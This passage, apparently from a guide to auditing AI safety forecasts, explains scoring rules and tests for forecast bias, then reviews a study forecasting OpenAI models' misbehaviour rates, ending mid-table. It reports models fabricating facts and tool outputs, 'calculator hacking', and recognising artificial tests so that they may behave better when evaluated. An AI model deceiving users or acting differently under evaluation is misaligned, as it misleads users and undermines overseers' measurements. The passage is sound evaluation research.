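A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the baseline, and a negative value is worse than the baseline. Against a baseline of 20% for every test, Carla's skill is 0.94 and Ben's is −0.56. The forecaster of the 100 incidents has a skill of 0 against a baseline of 1%. Against a baseline of 50%, the same forecasts would have a skill of 0.96, which is why 50% is a poor baseline for rare harms. In a real audit, the 20% baseline would be unfair, since nobody would have known beforehand that the model would pass a fifth of the tests. The pass rate of earlier models would be a better choice.

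Lu (2025) cautions in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* that raw scores from different studies are not directly comparable, because the questions differ in difficulty. OpenAI's model o3 scored 0.135 on 334 questions from Metaculus, the public forecasting site. Human crowds had scored 0.149 and 0.121 in earlier studies with other questions. Differences in difficulty could therefore explain why o3 seems to have beaten one crowd and lost to the other.

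### The dispute over Metaculus's AI questions

Metaculus's record on AI led to an argument about what counts as a good Brier score. In March 2023, Vasco Grilo reported in *Exploring Metaculus’ community predictions* that the site's track-record page gave its community forecast a score of 0.237 on questions in the category "artificial intelligence". The community forecast is the median of users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. Grilo called this close to random, because always saying 50% scores 0.25. He also calculated that giving every question a probability of 36.5%, the average outcome, would have scored slightly better than the community, at 0.232, though that average was known only in hindsight.

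Metaculus replied later that year that 0.237 was based on only some of its AI questions. On all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions, the community scored 0.207, and a forecast that gives more weight to users with a good record scored 0.182. Guessing probabilities at random would score 0.33 on average.

Metaculus also argued that 0.207 can be a respectable score on hard questions. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a probability of p should expect a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is worse than 0.207 whenever p is between about 29% and 71%. To estimate how much luck could affect the score, Metaculus treated the community's average forecast on each question as the true probability and simulated the outcomes. Even with these forecasts assumed correct, the community scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations. Metaculus concluded that the data could not rule out perfect calibration,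 and so could not show that the forecasts were near chance.

The second half of that conclusion doesn't follow. Grilo complained that the forecasts contained little information, and a calibrated forecast can contain almost none, as Ann's did. A better answer is to compare the community with a fair baseline, and Grilo himself published such a comparison in April 2023, in *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors*. His baseline probability for each new question was (number of yes outcomes + 1) ÷ (number of outcomes + 2), counting the questions in related categories that had resolved by the time the new one opened.

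This rule scored 0.248 on 56 AI questions. The community scored 0.210 on 64, which implies a skill of roughly 0.15, though the two sets of questions differed. Metaculus's weighted forecast scored 0.160 according to Grilo's figures, a skill of about 0.35. The community did better than chance, but not by much. A forecaster would also score 0.210 by giving 54.2% to every event that happened and 45.8% to every event that did not. On questions about all topics, the community scored 0.127 and the same rule scored 0.247, which gives the community a skill of almost 0.5. Metaculus suspects that AI questions are harder than most, which would explain the gap, but worse judgement about AI would also explain it.

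Timing affects these scores too. Metaculus weights each forecast by how long it stood, so the average includes late updates made when the answer may have been nearly obvious. The community's time-weighted score on AI questions was 0.210, compared with 0.226 a tenth of the way through each question's life.

The evidence is also old and covers only a few dozen questions. Metaculus's more recent *AI forecasting in 2026* compares how well AI programs and professionals forecast, so it doesn't show whether people have become better at forecasting AI.

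### Dates, quantities and ranges

A developer that forecasts when a model will cross a capability threshold may spread its probability over many dates. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, treats this as a series of yes-or-no forecasts, one for each date, about whether the event will have happened by then:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx

F(x) is the stated probability that the outcome will be at or below x. H(x) is 0 when x is below the actual outcome and 1 otherwise. Suppose the developer gives a 20% chance that its model will cross the threshold by the end of January, 50% by the end of February, 90% by the end of March and 100% by the end of April, and the model crosses it in March. In monthly steps, the score is 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.01 + 0 = 0.30 months. If the developer had been certain of February, it would have scored 1 month, because its forecast was one month off. The CRPS can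 therefore compare a forecast that gives a full distribution with one that gives a single date. If the model still hasn't crossed the threshold when the audit is due, the auditor can score the dates that have passed.

The CRPS works equally well for quantities, such as the length of task an AI agent can complete. Metaculus reported a CRPS of 0.096 for the community and 0.172 for a forecast that spread its probability evenly, on 88 numerical and date questions about AI with each range rescaled from 0 to 1. In a 2023 review, the research funder Open Philanthropy used a logarithmic score and found that about 70% of Metaculus's forecasts in an AI tournament beat an even spread. Their average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's numerical questions (higher is better on this scale).

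The CRPS penalizes overconfidence fairly lightly. Metaculus's weighted forecast had a CRPS of 0.103, almost the same as the community forecast's, but did worse on the logarithmic score. The weighted forecast pushes probabilities further towards the extremes, which worsens its score when the community is already too confident.

Many companies give only a range. The simplest check is coverage, the share of ranges that contain the outcome. Ranges with a stated confidence of 80% should contain it about 80% of the time. With ten independent ranges, though, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has about a 12% chance that six or fewer contain the outcome. A company can also game coverage by giving absurdly wide ranges most of the time. The interval score discourages this by adding the width of the range to a penalty for missing the outcome. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance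 between the outcome and the nearer end of the range.

The fictitious chatbot's rate of deceptive replies turned out to be 84 per 100,000. If the company had given 40–60 as an 80% range, its interval score would be 20 + 10 × 24 = 260. A range of 40–140 contains the actual rate, so it would score only its width, 100. The interval score suits the timelines that the EU code asks companies for, if the companies state their confidence.

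### Rates, and averages over many behaviours

Forecasts of misbehaviour rates call for a score that takes account of sample size. Williams and colleagues used the binomial negative log-likelihood for their hypothesis tests:

NLL = −[K ln(p) + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]

N is the number of replies in the sample, K is the number that contain misbehavior, and p is the forecast rate. The total is the sum of a logarithmic score for each reply, and dividing it by N gives the average per reply. A forecast of zero would score infinitely badly if even one reply contained misbehavior. To prevent this, Williams and colleagues converted the counts behind their forecasts into rates with the formula (K + ½) ÷ (N + 1), which turns zero in 100,000 into about 0.5 in 100,000.

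Few people can interpret a log-likelihood, so the team described its results mainly with multiplicative error, which is the larger of the forecast and the outcome divided by the smaller. This measure suits release decisions, where people mostly want to know whether a problem could be several times worse than forecast. To show the direction of the error as well, an auditor can use the logarithm of the ratio of forecast to outcome, which is negative for an underestimate and positive for an overestimate.

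Multiplicative error is also unstable for rare behaviours. GPT-5.2 produced extremist content at a rate of 0.8 per 100,000 in a sample of about 200,000 conversations, which is about two replies. One more or one fewer would have changed the rate by half.

Averaging log-likelihood over behaviours also gives most weight to the common ones. For extremist content from GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.3 per 100,000 and the measured rate was 4.6, or 3.5 times the forecast. For fabricated facts, the forecast was 127.2 and the measured rate was 322.3, or 2.5 times the forecast. Although the second error is smaller as a ratio, it lowers the average log-likelihood about 40 times as much, relative to a perfect forecast. When the team compared its forecasts with the "no change" baseline, fabricated facts and lying about tools each affected the average over four times as much as all 11 kinds of disallowed content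 combined, even when the sizes of those 11 differences were added up so that none cancelled out.

Averaging the multiplicative errors weights each behaviour equally, but one extreme miss can dominate the mean. If nine forecasts are off by a factor of 1.2 and one by a factor of 20, the mean error is a factor of 3.1 and the median is 1.2. Neither the mean nor the median accounts for harm, so a needless request for confirmation can count as much as sexual content involving a minor. An auditor can weight the behaviours by severity if she fixes the weights before seeing the outcomes. Either way, she should publish the error for each behaviour.

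## How can bias be told from noise when few forecasts have resolved?

The commuter who promised her colleague a 30-minute drive every morning was too low by 6, 4, 11, 5 and 9 minutes. An auditor can split errors like these with an identity that holds for any set of forecasts:

Mean squared error = (mean error)² + variance of the errors

Her mean squared error is 55.8. Her average error of 7 minutes, squared, contributes 49 of this, and the variation around that average contributes the other 6.8. Bias therefore accounts for nearly nine tenths of her mean squared error that week.

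The split describes only those five mornings, and an average of five errors depends partly on luck. Given how much her errors varied, a standard 95% confidence interval puts her long-run bias between 3.4 and 10.6 minutes. The interval excludes zero, so her colleague can fairly expect her to keep underestimating. But the calculation assumes the mornings are independent. If roadworks slowed the traffic all week, the five errors share a cause and are closer to one piece of evidence than five.

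Now suppose the colleague had heard only about Monday, when the drive took 36 minutes. The formula would give a squared bias of 36 and a variance of zero, but the variance is zero only because there is just one drive. Monday's error could have come from a bias of 6 minutes with no noise, no bias and bad traffic, or a bias of 12 minutes and an unusually clear road.

Bias and noise are even harder to tell apart in probability forecasts, because a forecast of 20% misses the outcome by either 20 or 80 percentage points even when the probability is exactly right. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) calls it "difficult, arguably impossible" to separate the two in forecasts of a single event. Its example is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast that Hillary Clinton had a 70% chance of winning in 2016, which nobody will ever be able to classify as biased, noisy or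 correct. The exceptions are forecasts of 0% or 100% that fail, since those must have been wrong.

### Testing probabilities against the number of events

Suppose a panel gives each of ten models from ten unrelated companies a 20% chance of passing a hard hacking test. The panel expects about two to pass, but five do. To test the panel for bias, the auditor assumes that every stated probability was correct and calculates the probability that luck alone would produce a result at least this extreme. This probability is the p-value, and a value below 0.05 is conventionally called statistically significant.

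If ten independent forecasts of 20% are correct, five or more of the events will happen 3.3% of the time, so observing five gives a one-sided p-value of 0.033. A one-sided test is fair only if the auditor decided beforehand to look for underestimates. If she would have reported an error in either direction, she should double the p-value to 0.066.

Real forecasts rarely all have the same probability. The auditor then needs the Poisson-binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of events when the probabilities differ. She starts with a 100% chance of zero events and adds the forecasts one at a time. After each new forecast with probability p, the chance of k events is:

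New P(k) = old P(k) × (1 − p) + old P(k − 1) × p

If forecasts of 10%, 20% and 50% are well calibrated and the events are independent, there is a 36% chance that none of the events happens, 49% that one does, 14% that two do and 1% that all three do. If two happened, the one-sided p-value would be 0.15, the chance of two or more. A spreadsheet can do the same calculation for hundreds of forecasts.

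When forecast probabilities are low, the test can detect underestimates much sooner than overestimates. If none of the ten models had passed, p would have been 0.11, so no result could have shown that the panel's 20% was too high. Showing an overestimate would take 14 forecasts of 20%, or 299 forecasts of 1%, with no events. So if a forecaster of rare harms has no proven overestimates, an auditor can conclude little about whether that forecaster exaggerates.

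### Spiegelhalter's z

The statistician David Spiegelhalter proposed a test that compares the Brier score with the score that a calibrated forecaster should expect:

z = Σ (o − p)(1 − 2p) ÷ √[Σ (1 − 2p)² p(1 − p)]

The panel's Brier score is 0.34, compared with an expected score of 0.16 if its probabilities were correct, and z is 2.4. The bell curve gives a one-sided p-value of 0.009. The exact calculation gave 0.033, which is almost four times as large, so with ten forecasts the bell curve makes the evidence look stronger than it is. With samples this small, the auditor should simulate the outcomes instead of using the curve.

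The z-test also measures something slightly different from bias. The factor (1 − 2p) gives no weight to forecasts of 50% and reverses the sign of the error for forecasts above 50%. Suppose a forecaster gives ten events a 20% chance and ten others an 80% chance, and four of the first ten and all of the second ten happen. The forecasts were 20 percentage points too low in both groups, but z is zero because the errors cancel. The count test detects the bias, since 14 events happened when the forecaster expected ten (p = 0.024). Spiegelhalter's z is better at detecting overconfidence, where low forecasts are too low and high ones too high.

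### Testing errors that have a size

For misbehaviour rates, the simplest check is the sign test. The auditor ignores the size of each error and counts how many forecasts were too low. An unbiased forecaster should be too low about half the time, so a run of n underestimates has a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ. Three in a row, as with harassment in the three simulations described earlier, give a one-sided p-value of 0.125. The p-value doesn't fall below 0.05 until there are five in a row, or six if the auditor would have reported a run in either direction.

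Auditors can also compare a forecast with a baseline using the paired sign-flip test, which takes into account the sizes of the differences as well as their signs. Suppose an auditor scores a forecast and a "no change" baseline on four behaviours, with lower scores being better, and subtracts the baseline's score from the forecast's for each behaviour. The differences are −5, −3, −2 and +1, so the forecast did better on three behaviours and its total advantage is 9 points.

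If the two methods were equally good, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The auditor therefore lists all 16 ways of assigning plus and minus signs to the numbers 5, 3, 2 and 1, and calculates the sum for each. Only two of the sums, −11 and −9, are at least as favourable to the forecast as the actual result, so the p-value is 2/16, or 0.125.

The number of behaviours limits how strong the evidence can be. Four behaviours give 16 sign patterns, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/16. Nine give 512, so it cannot fall below 1/512, or about 0.002, even if the forecast does better by a wide margin on all nine. Williams and colleagues ran this test on nine categories, and their p-value of 0.047 means that 24 of the 512 patterns were at least as favourable to their simulation.

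A biased forecast can still beat a baseline. For example, a forecast that is always half the true rate can easily beat one that is always a tenth of it. The auditor can use the sign-flip test to check for bias by replacing the score differences with signed errors, such as the logarithm of the ratio of forecast to outcome. If all the errors have the same sign, the result matches that of the sign test. If a few small errors have the opposite sign, the sign-flip test loses less power than the sign test because it gives small errors less weight.

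### Estimating the bias with a prior

To work out the chance that the panel is calibrated, which is not the p-value of 0.033, the auditor must say how plausible a bias was before she saw the outcomes. Suppose she gave a 60% chance that the panel's 20% was right, a 20% chance that the true rate was 10%, and a 20% chance that it was 35%. She multiplies each prior probability by the chance of exactly five passes at that rate, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

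| True pass rate | Prior probability | Chance of five passes in ten | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.1% | under 1% |
| 20% | 60% | 2.6% | 34% |
| 35% | 20% | 15.4% | 66% |

Even though the result is "significant", she still gives a one-in-three chance that the panel was calibrated. Her best estimate of the true rate is about 30%, the average of the three rates weighted by the last column. She therefore estimates the bias at 10 percentage points, although the raw gap between forecasts and outcomes is 30 points.

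Another auditor might have started with 90% confidence in the panel and 5% on each alternative. She would end up 75% confident that it was calibrated and estimate the bias at only 4 points. With ten forecasts, the choice of prior matters about as much as the data, so an audit should publish the prior and show what happens under a more sceptical one. (Forecasters who adjust their next forecast for past errors use the same kind of estimate.)

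### How often a real bias would show up

Power is the chance that a test detects a bias that exists. Suppose the true pass rate is 35%, so the panel's forecast of 20% is a serious underestimate. The count test at the 5% level detects this bias only if there are at least five passes in ten, which happens just a quarter of the time.

| | 10 forecasts of 20% | 50 forecasts of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Events the forecaster expects | 2 | 10 |
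| Fewest events that give p below 0.05 | 5 | 16 |
| Chance of at least that many if the true rate is 20% | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Chance of at least that many if the true rate is 35% | 25% | 72% |

Fifty forecasts raise the power to 72%, and it takes nearly 60 to reach 80%, a common minimum for a well-designed study. Few audits of AI safety forecasts have that many resolved questions. A finding of no significant bias therefore means very little unless the auditors also report how large a bias they could have detected.

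Low power also leads auditors to overestimate the biases they find. With ten forecasts, the result is significant only if at least half of the events happen, which gives an estimated bias of 30 points or more. If the true bias is 15 points, every significant estimate will be at least twice as large. A company that corrected its forecasts by the published amount would then overcorrect.

Comparisons between forecasters are also unreliable when few questions have resolved. Lu criticises an earlier study of AI forecasters for using only 30 questions, and cites an analysis that Nikos published in 2023 of a tournament with 50 questions. In that analysis, a forecaster whose probabilities were quite noisy beat a perfect forecaster 24% of the time.

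To tell bias from noise in forecasts of misbehaviour rates, an auditor needs results from more model releases, and developers bring those out only a few times a year. A sample of 700,000 conversations from one release measures the error of one forecast very precisely, but it doesn't show whether the method usually errs in the same direction. Even five releases may be too few, because a method that underestimates a behaviour four times out of five has only a 33% chance of underestimating it in all five.

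### Forecasts that fail together

The panel's ten forecasts concerned unrelated companies, but most real sets of forecasts are less varied. If an unexpected advance in training makes every new model better at hacking, a panel that did not foresee it will underestimate all of them. If a developer forecasts 20 behaviours with the same simulation, one software fault can make all 20 forecasts wrong. Because such errors share a cause, they are much weaker evidence of bias than the same number of independent errors.

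If every pair of errors has the same correlation r, the effective number of forecasts is:

Effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

The effective number of forecasts is the number of independent forecasts whose average error would be as uncertain as that of the correlated set. For n forecasts whose errors have a pairwise correlation of r, it is n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r). With 20 forecasts and a correlation of 0.3, that is 20 ÷ 6.7, or about three. Adding more forecasts of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which here is about 3.3.

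A significant result may no longer be significant if the outcomes are correlated. If the outcomes of the ten hacking tests had a correlation of 0.3, then under the beta-binomial, a common model of linked events, five or more passes would happen 16% of the time even if the panel's 20% forecast was correct. This raises the p-value from 0.03 to 0.16.

Auditors seldom know r, so they usually group forecasts that are likely to fail together and treat each group as one unit. Suppose a company forecasts the rates of five behaviours in each of four releases. Its forecasts average 0.41, 0.90, 0.50 and 1.11 times the measured rates in the four releases, with similar errors within each release. If the auditor treats these as 20 independent forecasts, the typical forecast is 0.67 times the outcome, with a 95% interval of about 0.53 to 0.85, which looks like a clear underestimate.

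She then averages the errors within each release, on a logarithmic scale, and calculates the interval from the four averages. The estimate is still 0.67, but the interval now runs from 0.31 to 1.43, which includes 1, so the company might have no bias. The second interval is the right one if the company plans to use the same method for its next release, because that release will have its own shared error.

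Forecasts from an expert panel fall into overlapping groups, by expert and by question. If 50 experts answer the same ten questions, the auditor has 500 forecasts but only ten outcomes. Grouping by expert accounts for some people being habitually gloomy. But if a single surprise made all 50 experts wrong, the auditor must also group by question to avoid counting that surprise 50 times.

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) calculated confidence intervals by resampling. They had each AI model forecast 965 news events five times, producing 4,825 forecasts per model. They then drew 965 questions at random, with repeats allowed, keeping all five forecasts for each question together. They repeated this 2,000 times to see how much the results varied. An auditor can resample whole releases in the same way, but with only three or four releases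 the intervals are usually too narrow.

### The BIN model

The identity at the start of this section treats everything except the average error as noise. This is too crude for probabilities, because a good forecaster's probabilities should vary with the evidence. Satopää and colleagues' BIN model therefore splits accuracy into bias, information and noise.

They explain the terms with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. A forecaster who sees neither toss should say 25%. One who sees the first toss should say 50% after a head and 0% after a tail, and this variation is information because it correlates with the outcome. Someone who believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time would say 36% without seeing a toss, which is bias. Another forecaster sees a toss of an unrelated coin, mistakes it for the real one, and also says 50% or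 0%. Her forecasts average the correct 25%, but their variation is unrelated to the outcome, so it is noise.

The model applies the same idea to real events. It assumes that an event happens if a hidden total of all the relevant evidence, Z\*, is above zero, and that each forecaster has an imperfect reading of that total, Z. Both follow a bell curve. Three quantities then describe a group of forecasters:

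- Bias = average of Z − average of Z\*
- Information = covariance of Z and Z\* (how far the reading moves with the truth)
- Noise = variance of Z − information

Forecasters turn their readings into probabilities without realising that the readings contain bias or noise. If they realised, they would correct for it, and nobody could detect it from their forecasts. The researchers estimate the three quantities from the forecasts and outcomes together, starting with a prior that treats all values as equally likely.

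*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) describes how each kind of error looks on a reliability diagram. Bias moves the points up or down, while noise rotates them, which makes the forecasts too extreme or too cautious. The BIN model therefore classifies overconfidence as noise, although many people would call it a bias. An auditor who reports "mostly noise" from this model should make clear that the forecaster may still be consistently overconfident.

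#### What it found in geopolitical tournaments

Satopää and colleagues (2021) applied the model to the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of people forecast world events between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. They reworded the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, because an average bias would otherwise have no clear meaning. Each comparison of forecasts made 30 days before the outcome used 87 to 191 questions, and each group typically had 50 to 120 forecasters per question.

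Changes happened on about 19% of the questions. Untrained individuals overestimated the chance of change, with an estimated bias of 0.46 on the model's scale. A forecaster with that bias and no information about a question would say 33% instead of 19%. Superforecasters had almost no bias, much less noise and more information. In the model, lower noise accounted for about half of their advantage over untrained individuals, lower bias for a third, and better information for the rest.

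Training in probability mainly reduced noise and hardly changed bias, which was surprising because its designers meant it to correct biases such as ignoring how often similar events happen. Working in teams reduced both noise and bias.

In about the last ten days before an outcome, superforecasters became more biased than ordinary trained teams, because their average forecast fell below the true frequency of change. The researchers suspect competition was the cause. A forecaster who says 0% with a week to go gains a little on most questions and loses heavily on the rare surprise, which can be a good gamble for someone who wants to finish first. Auditors should look for the same pattern in late-stage safety forecasts when forecasters compete for rank.

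#### Whether safety forecasts are numerous enough

The model needs yes-or-no questions with known outcomes, preferably around a hundred or more, and many forecasters on each. In simulations with 100 questions, the estimates were usually close to the true values. Estimates from real data were less precise. For untrained teams in the Good Judgment Project, the model used 87 questions and put the bias between 0.13 and 0.72. A forecaster with no information and a bias in that range would give events that happen 18% of the time a probability between about 21% and about 42%.

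Most sets of AI safety forecasts fall short of even that. The Forecasting Research Institute's report had 38 outcomes, and Metaculus's reply to Grilo had 64. A single developer usually has only a few releases, and its forecasts are often rates, which the BIN model does not cover.

The questions are also less independent than the tournament's, which ranged from bond yields to Arctic sea ice. Satopää and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.12 between forecasts on different tournament questions. (The r in the formula above concerns errors, not forecasts.) Their method tolerates mild to moderate dependence, but they warn that economic indicators may be so closely linked that each application would need its own model. Questions about AI are similarly linked, since the pace of progress affects nearly all of them.

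AI forecasters can supply far more data. In the study by Turtel and colleagues, a model trained with the Brier score and one trained with the logarithmic score had almost identical Brier scores (0.1648 and 0.1653). According to the BIN analysis, the Brier-trained model's improvement came mainly from information, while much more of the other model's improvement came from lower noise. The difference held when the researchers repeated the training with other random seeds, though some other BIN results depended on how they combined the five forecasts. Nobody has shown that patterns on general news questions carry over to AI safety.

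A developer with few resolved forecasts can still measure the noise in its forecasts by repeating a simulation on a fresh sample of conversations, or by asking several staff members to forecast the same quantity independently, and seeing how much the answers differ. Neither method reveals bias, because all the answers may be wrong in the same direction. Averaging the answers would do little to remove that bias, since Satopää and colleagues found in their later paper that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise.

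### Testing many behaviours, and naming a bias afterwards

Suppose an auditor tests 20 behaviours separately for bias at the 5% level. If the forecasts have no bias and the tests are independent, she has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each test needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, even if the tests are correlated.

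The 0.0025 threshold is very hard to meet when there are few releases. Under the sign test, a single behaviour would need nine underestimates in nine releases. It is usually better to choose one main test in advance, such as whether the average error across all 20 behaviours is below zero, and to treat the individual results as leads to follow up.

An auditor can also run many tests without realising it. After seeing the errors, she might notice that forecasts were worst for common behaviours, new ones, or those involving tools. If she looks at five such groupings, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, she has a 23% chance of finding a pattern in noise, and she will probably think of a plausible explanation for it.

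When their simulation failed to beat the "no change" baseline overall, Williams and colleagues suggested that it has "some fixed bias term" that mainly affects behaviours whose rates did not change much. They may be right, but the same pattern would appear without a fixed bias. When a rate hardly changes, the "no change" forecast is nearly perfect by definition, so any forecast with some error will tend to do worse, whether the error is bias or noise.

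A bias noticed in old data is a hypothesis. To test it, the auditor preregisters its direction, its rough size and the behaviours it affects, then waits for the next release. If the bias has a suspected cause, such as a software fault, the developer can sometimes test the hypothesis sooner by fixing the fault and rerunning the old simulation.

### Checking a growing record

An ordinary p-value is valid only if the auditor fixed the sample size in advance. Because outcomes arrive one release at a time, she may want to repeat the test after each. If she tests at the 5% level on five evenly spaced occasions and stops at the first significant result, her chance of a false alarm is about 14%. With ten tests it is about 19%, and it keeps rising as she adds more.

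*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) recommends e-values instead. An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if the forecasts are calibrated. It works like a bet against the forecaster at odds the forecaster should consider fair. The auditor starts with $1 and stakes all her money on every bet. If the forecasts are calibrated, the chance that she ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, however often she checks. She can therefore stop and report miscalibration as soon as she reaches $20.

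Their paper deals with forecasts that give a full range of possible values, but yes-or-no forecasts are easier to follow. Suppose the auditor suspects that events given a 20% chance happen 35% of the time. She multiplies her money by 0.35 ÷ 0.20 = 1.75 each time an event happens, and by 0.65 ÷ 0.80 = 0.8125 each time it doesn't. If 20% is correct, she breaks even on average, because 0.2 × 1.75 + 0.8 × 0.8125 = 1.

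After five events in ten forecasts, she has 5.8 units. That is some evidence against the forecaster, but well short of 20 units, even though the ordinary test gave p = 0.03. The standard is stricter because it lets her check the results at any time. If the events kept happening half the time, she would pass 20 units after 18 forecasts. If the true rate was 35%, she would typically need about 50 forecasts, which is close to the result of the power calculation.

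The auditor must set the odds for each bet before she knows its outcome. She can multiply the e-values from separate bets only if each bet is still fair given the results of the earlier ones, which may not hold for forecasts that resolve together. For a release with 20 behaviours, she can calculate an e-value for each behaviour and average them, which is valid even if they are correlated. She can then multiply these averages across releases, provided the developer made each new set of forecasts after the previous outcomes were known.

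Tracking forecasts over time can also reveal biases that cancel out in the overall record. Arnold and colleagues describe a weather forecaster whose predictions lean one way for six months and the other way for the next six. A single check at the end of the year could miss both biases. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) recommends plotting the e-value as it develops. A rising line marks a period of miscalibration, while a falling line suggests either that the forecasts are calibrated or that the type of error has changed. AI developers often revise their methods between releases, so an underestimate in the spring and an overestimate in the autumn could easily cancel out over the year.

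### What each pattern permits an auditor to conclude

The table assumes that the auditor chose the test before seeing the outcomes.

| Pattern seen | Reading it permits | Further data needed |
|---|---|---|
| One large miss | This forecast was badly wrong. The miss could be bias or noise. | Repeat runs of the method to measure its noise, and outcomes from later releases |
| Five events from ten independent forecasts of 20% | The probabilities were probably too low, but the size of the bias is very uncertain. | About 50 further independent forecasts |
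| No events from ten forecasts of 20% | Nothing about overestimation, because even this result could easily be luck | At least 14 forecasts in all, and hundreds if the stated probability is 1% |
| One behaviour underestimated in three releases out of three | A lean is plausible for this behaviour and this method. | At least two more releases, or three if an overestimate would also have counted |
| Nearly all behaviours underestimated in one release | Something shared probably went wrong in that release. It may not recur. | Several more releases, and a search for a common cause |
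| Large errors in both directions | Mostly noise, or opposite biases that cancel | Groups of behaviours named in advance and tested on the next release |
| One behaviour in 20 with p below 0.05 | About what chance would produce | A test of that behaviour alone on new outcomes |
| A forecast that beats its baseline but is usually too low | The forecast is useful and may also be biased. | A separate test of the signed errors, grouped by release |
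| No significant bias in a handful of forecasts | Only very large biases are unlikely. | A confidence interval for the bias, and a calculation of the test's power |

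## How accurate were OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour after release?

Williams and colleagues used deployment simulation to make 60 forecasts, one for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in three successive OpenAI models. The typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5, and the worst by a factor of 21. GPT-5.4 was the only model whose forecasts the team finalised before seeing the outcomes. For that model, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming each kind of misbehaviour would occur at the same rate as in the previous model.

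### How the team made the forecasts

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) from August 2025 to March 2026. For each new model, the team replayed randomly chosen user messages from conversations with an earlier model and had GPT-5 grade both the simulated replies and the real ones.

Eleven of the 20 behaviours are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate speech or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming first-hand experience of the physical world. The retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are weaker evidence than those for GPT-5.4, because the team could have adjusted its method in light of known outcomes.

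One argument for replaying real conversations is that models often recognise artificial tests and may behave better in them. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The model labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. OpenAI reports a figure of 5.1% for replayed conversations.

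The measured rates exclude ChatGPT's business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The team also replayed only one reply per conversation, so the method cannot detect problems that develop as a model and a user influence each other over many turns. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

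### Three hypotheses and two baselines

For GPT-5.4, the team registered three hypotheses:

1. The simulation would forecast rates more accurately than a "no change" baseline.
2. It would also be more accurate than forecasts from "challenging prompts", which are real user requests that made earlier models misbehave.
3. No new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in ChatGPT at a rate above about 3 in 100,000.

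For each behaviour, the team plotted the three earlier models' scores on challenging prompts against their real-world rates, on logarithmic scales, and fitted a straight line. They then used the line to convert GPT-5.4's score into an expected rate. With only three points per line, this baseline was likely to produce some very large errors.

A search of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, which supports the third hypothesis. The team also checked whether its search would have caught "calculator hacking", a behaviour new in GPT-5.1 in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while acting as if it had looked something up. An automated search of the simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have exposed this before release. But calculator hacking is one fairly common behaviour, and the team describes the result as limited evidence of how well the search would find others.

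### Forecasting whether a rate will rise or fall

To forecast whether a rate would rise or fall, the team compared the simulated rates of the old and new models. It could make the same comparison using challenging prompts for nine kinds of disallowed content in three releases, a total of 27 cases. The first and third rows below are the study's own counts, and the others are recounts from its list of cases.

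| Cases | Simulation right | Challenging prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| Real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Real rate changed by less | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All cases | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| All cases except ties | 17 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| GPT-5.4 only | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

The simulation did very well when the real change was large. When the change was small, neither method did much better than a coin toss, but mistakes about small changes matter less to a developer.

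The score of 12 against 7 overstates the simulation's advantage over challenging prompts. None of the four models had failed any of the challenging prompts about extremism, so the prompts gave a tie for that behaviour in all three releases, and the team counted each tie as wrong. This is reasonable, because a test that no model fails cannot predict an increase. But without those three cases, the simulation was right about 9 of the 10 remaining large changes and the prompts about 7. With the same cases excluded, the two methods were almost equally accurate across changes of all sizes. They were equally accurate for GPT-5.4, the only release for which the forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcome.

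### Forecasting the rates themselves

The table shows all 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, from the most severe underestimate to the largest overestimate. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured | Forecast ÷ measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 0.05 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.28 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 0.33 |
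| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 0.39 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 0.45 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 0.58 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 0.60 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 | 0.64 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 0.64 |
| Other sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 0.84 |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 0.84 |
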